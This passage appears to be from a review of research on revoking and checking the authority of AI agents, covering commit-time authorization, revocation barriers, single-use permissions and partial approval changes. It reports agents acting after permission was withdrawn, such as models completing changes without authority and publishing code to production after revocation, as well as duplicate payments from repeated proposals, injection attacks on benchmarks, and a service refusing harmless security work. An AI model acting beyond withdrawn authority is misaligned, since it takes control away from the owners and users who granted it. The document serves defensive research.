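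A shorter reservation limits this exposure but may expire before the agent's software can use it. When 16 requests for different tickets arrived together, about 96 per cent finished within a 100-millisecond window, and nearly all did within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 requests were for the same ticket, only one succeeded, however long the window, because the first change gave the ticket a new version and so invalidated the other 15 reservations.

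### What a revocation has to reach

Revoking an approval doesn't necessarily stop work that has already left the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. A queue at another company has already accepted a message from the task, so a remote worker can still complete the action. Zhu and Wang propose recording a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant, and placing a barrier at each service that could still act on that grant. In their tests, the late action went through when there was no barrier, even if the task had been cancelled or the cut-off recorded.

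Software also has to know which permissions a revocation removes. Suppose an organisation lets one agent export data, and that agent passes the permission to a second. If the organisation then revokes the first agent's permission, the second agent loses its permission too, unless the organisation had also granted it one directly. Before the revocation, a list of who may export data is the same whether or not that direct grant exists. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that a system must remember more than current permissions to always answer correctly who keeps access.

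The same study also tested whether models could work out the correct decision themselves. Each test paired two histories that needed opposite decisions, and a model had to get both right. Four open-weight models solved zero to two of 16 pairs when given a short extract of the events, and 15 or 16 when given the correct current decision from a trusted source. Because the models did well only when given the decision, the software that holds the records should make it.

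### Five models and a withdrawn approval

A careful agent might notice that it no longer has authority and stop. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Midway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Each task had two such alterations, so each model had 36 runs for each kind of signal.

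In one condition the agent received no signal. In another, a notice of the change arrived with the result of its preparation step. In the last, the agent could query a status tool at any time but received no prompt to do so. These are the runs in which the model completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
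| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some requests under its cybersecurity rules, which also block harmless security work. Across the whole study, it refused 107 of Fable 5's 288 runs. It refused every run of three tasks and no runs of six others. The remaining runs are a selected sample, so Fable 5's rates aren't directly comparable with the other models'.

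The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could reveal the change, so even a careful model acted without authority if it finished the job. The other 14 are a fairer test, because rereading a record would have revealed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma in 13.

The notice worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen's 15 failures include 12 runs in which it sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Opus 5 had likewise failed to recheck the clinic's location before booking, so giving a model access to current information seems much less reliable than delivering it. Even a notice can't help if the approval lapses after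 the model has read it, so the sink has to check as well.

When a protected sink made the final decision, no unauthorized change went through, but this was certain in advance because the sink and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 42 runs, there was still a legitimate way to finish, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable 5 found it in all 29 of the runs that Anthropic's service didn't refuse.

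Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three tasks. The official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

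### Publishing code after losing approval

In a longer experiment on the coding platform OpenHands, agents fixed a bug, ran the tests and published the result. They needed separate permissions to publish to production (the live version) and staging (a version for trying out changes). In some runs, the owner revoked the production permission after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

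GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs in which the only check was that the code repository hadn't changed. All 12 runs published to production without permission, and all 12 fixes passed the tests. With CommitGate and a permission check inside the repository's own update, none of the 12 runs published to production. The agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. In 12 runs where nobody revoked permission, the agents always published to production normally.

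The refusals therefore didn't simply halt the work, but the release instructions had told the agents to use staging if they lost approval for production. An agent without that instruction might look for another way to reach production. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step in any condition, so their results provide little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

Steps taken to recover from a problem need the same authority check as the original action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports tests of 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority, including some that were part of a planned recovery. A system that relied on the earlier approval allowed all of them, while one that checked current authority at each sensitive step refused them all. The second system also completed all 16 recoveries in which the authority was still valid. These were local tests with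 no model deciding what to do.

### Delay and proof

CommitGate took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer to reach a decision than a simpler authorizer with the same evidence. It added less than a millisecond on average to a full exchange of 47 to 57 milliseconds, which included obtaining and using a reservation. The simpler authorizer also needed a reservation, so these differences reflect the extra time taken by CommitGate's own logic, not the time needed to involve a second service.

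Santos-Grueiro also proved the main safety properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Under the stated assumptions, a sink never applies a protected change without a complete, current justification, and nobody can use a reservation twice. The assumptions are that:

- every protected change passes through the sink
- the sink checks and writes in one indivisible step
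- the policy lists every fact that matters
- the services that sign claims do so honestly and never reuse a justification's identifier
- the services' clocks stay within a known distance of each other

Dropping an assumption can break the result. For example, if an approval service reuses an identifier, the mixture of approvals 3 and 4 can pass as one justification. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python programs used in the tests, and they don't cover recovery from crashes. The strongest guarantee is that an accepted change has a live approval given at the current version. This guarantee doesn't extend to the two prototypes that span two services, because neither fully meets the assumption about honest claims.

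### Permissions that end with part of a task

Commit-time authorization checks whether a change is still authorized, but it does not determine when a permission should end. A coding agent may need a file for only one part of a job but keep access until the whole job is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that ends such access sooner.

In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to two source files. It starts with access to the first file and its test. The task's contract lets the agent request the second file, but never a nearby file of packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it, and the agent makes the edit. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, removes them from the tools offered to the model and rejects any attempt to use them again. The model can't extend its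 access by writing that it still needs the file, because PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself.

These handles are close to Hardy's capabilities, and cancelling one works much like turning off the forwarding object that Miller and colleagues described.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same points but never cancelled it. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO refused every time, and the other version allowed it every time. In six tests with forbidden writes, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version blocked none. These results show that cancellation works, but the perfect scores follow from the design and don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission.

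Agents also completed fewer tasks when their access was cancelled. On tasks that needed temporary permissions, PORTICO's agents succeeded in 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of allowed tools. In a test on real code repositories, they completed 31 of 42 runs, while agents that kept their permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no trusted way to get it back. On the main set of 14 repository tasks, no agent did anything forbidden even with full access, so the results there are not evidence that cancelling permissions prevented harm.

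### One approval, two payments

An approval can also become invalid because the agent has already used it. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer. The bank makes the transfer, but its acknowledgement gets lost, and the agent proposes the transfer again. If the agent's software uses single-use tokens, it will reject the old token, but it may issue a new one based on the same confirmation, in which case the user pays twice.

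In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic replay" for a model proposing an action equivalent to one it has already proposed. They put models from three families in situations where the result of an action was uncertain. The model proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs, with no attacker involved. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement and 24 per cent after a handover or restart.

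Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of what the user confirmed and how many times the action may happen. Each permitted use moves from issued to prepared to committed, and only one request can prepare a given use. If the user allowed *b* uses, then

effects ≤ prepared uses ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*.

CapLease also gives the bank a fixed key for each use. If the agent's software crashes and tries again, it sends the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of making a second transfer. ScopeGate's identifier for repeated requests serves a similar purpose, but it helps only if the repeated request carries the same identifier. A model that proposes the transfer again from scratch may not supply it.

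CapLease prevented duplicates for all 282 actions tested, including when eight requests competed for one permission. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping a record of what the user confirmed, not from a special kind of token. Duplicate effects returned when the receiving service ignored the key. CapLease also depends on correct tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled state-changing tools as read-only, 97 per cent of 9,584 unsafe test cases got through.

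### When the user changes part of a request

Users sometimes withdraw only part of what they approved. Suppose someone asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, at no more than $100 each, then changes B's date. B's new flight costs $120, so booking it under the old approval would exceed the limit. But discarding the whole approval would make the user approve A's unchanged booking again.

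*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores the user's permissions and the facts they depend on as a graph. B's flight depends on B's date, so changing the date invalidates the flight and anything that follows from it. A's booking doesn't depend on B's date, so it stays approved. The software then asks only for the smallest set of missing facts or permissions, which here is a higher price limit for B. Some consequences need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, they must also accept the loss of $152.

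The researchers tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Agents made at least one change that broke a policy or lacked authorization in 75 of the 492 runs without the graph, compared with 8 with it. With the graph, they completed at least as many tasks in five of the six combinations of model and task type. Language models simulated the users and made most of the safety judgements, and a person settled disagreements.

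In a separate test built from recorded actions, the user could answer up to four questions. With the graph, the software completed 91.7 per cent of cases safely, compared with 69.4 per cent when it requested everything that was missing and 25 per cent when it restarted the approval. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for this test themselves, so it mainly shows that avoiding unnecessary questions leaves more of the limit for important ones. Their software rechecks the permissions just before it sends the call, but they could still change before the service acts. Only a check inside the service could close that gap.

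### Where a check at the sink falls short

A company that uses someone else's payment service can't make that service check the company's approvals. It can put a gateway in front, but an approval may lapse between the gateway's check and the payment. Many web services accept requests that are conditional on a record's version, which protects against a changed record but not a withdrawn permission. In Santos-Grueiro's study, the adapters for the three test services took only about 100 lines each on top of shared code. But the service's owner has to install the check, and the agent must have no other route to the same result. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) points out that an agent could send the same data by email, web request or command line, so protecting only one of these routes achieves little.

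The policy also has to name every relevant fact. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested four systems on 2,560 simulated attacks that Zheng and Yang had written to evaluate CONTINUITY:

| System | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|
| A narrower check that Shu used as a baseline | 93.75% |
| Shu's own reimplementation of commit-time authorization | 44.5% |
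| Shu's system, BSC-R | 25% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The attacks that got past BSC-R mostly relied on facts it didn't check, such as where a value had come from. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different sink. That is a reasonable defence of CommitGate, but it also implies that a check at the sink is only as good as its policy. CONTINUITY's perfect score is weak evidence that it is better, since its designers also wrote the attacks. In Santos-Grueiro's own comparison, CONTINUITY let a permit for version 7 of a ticket act on version 8, because it leaves checking the version to the application.

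Tying an approval to too many facts can block valid actions. When a policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, an edit to a field the agent had never read blocked a valid change. In another test, the sinks refused all nine harmless cases when any change at the service invalidated an approval, but allowed all nine when only relevant changes did.

Finally, an injected instruction can use a valid permission. When Shu added BSC-R's final check to an agent under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attackers succeeded in 1.616 per cent of runs, the same as without it. In those runs no permission had changed between the proposal and the action, so the check blocked nothing. Zheng and Yang likewise state that their system doesn't try to determine whether the user intended the right task.

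If the office manager approves a payment without noticing that the account belongs to a stranger, the grant is in force, the request matches it exactly, and nothing has changed since the approval. The payment service would correctly accept the justification as complete. Requiring the justification to show that the account is in the company's supplier register would stop this payment, but it would also block genuine new suppliers, as ScopeGate's list does.
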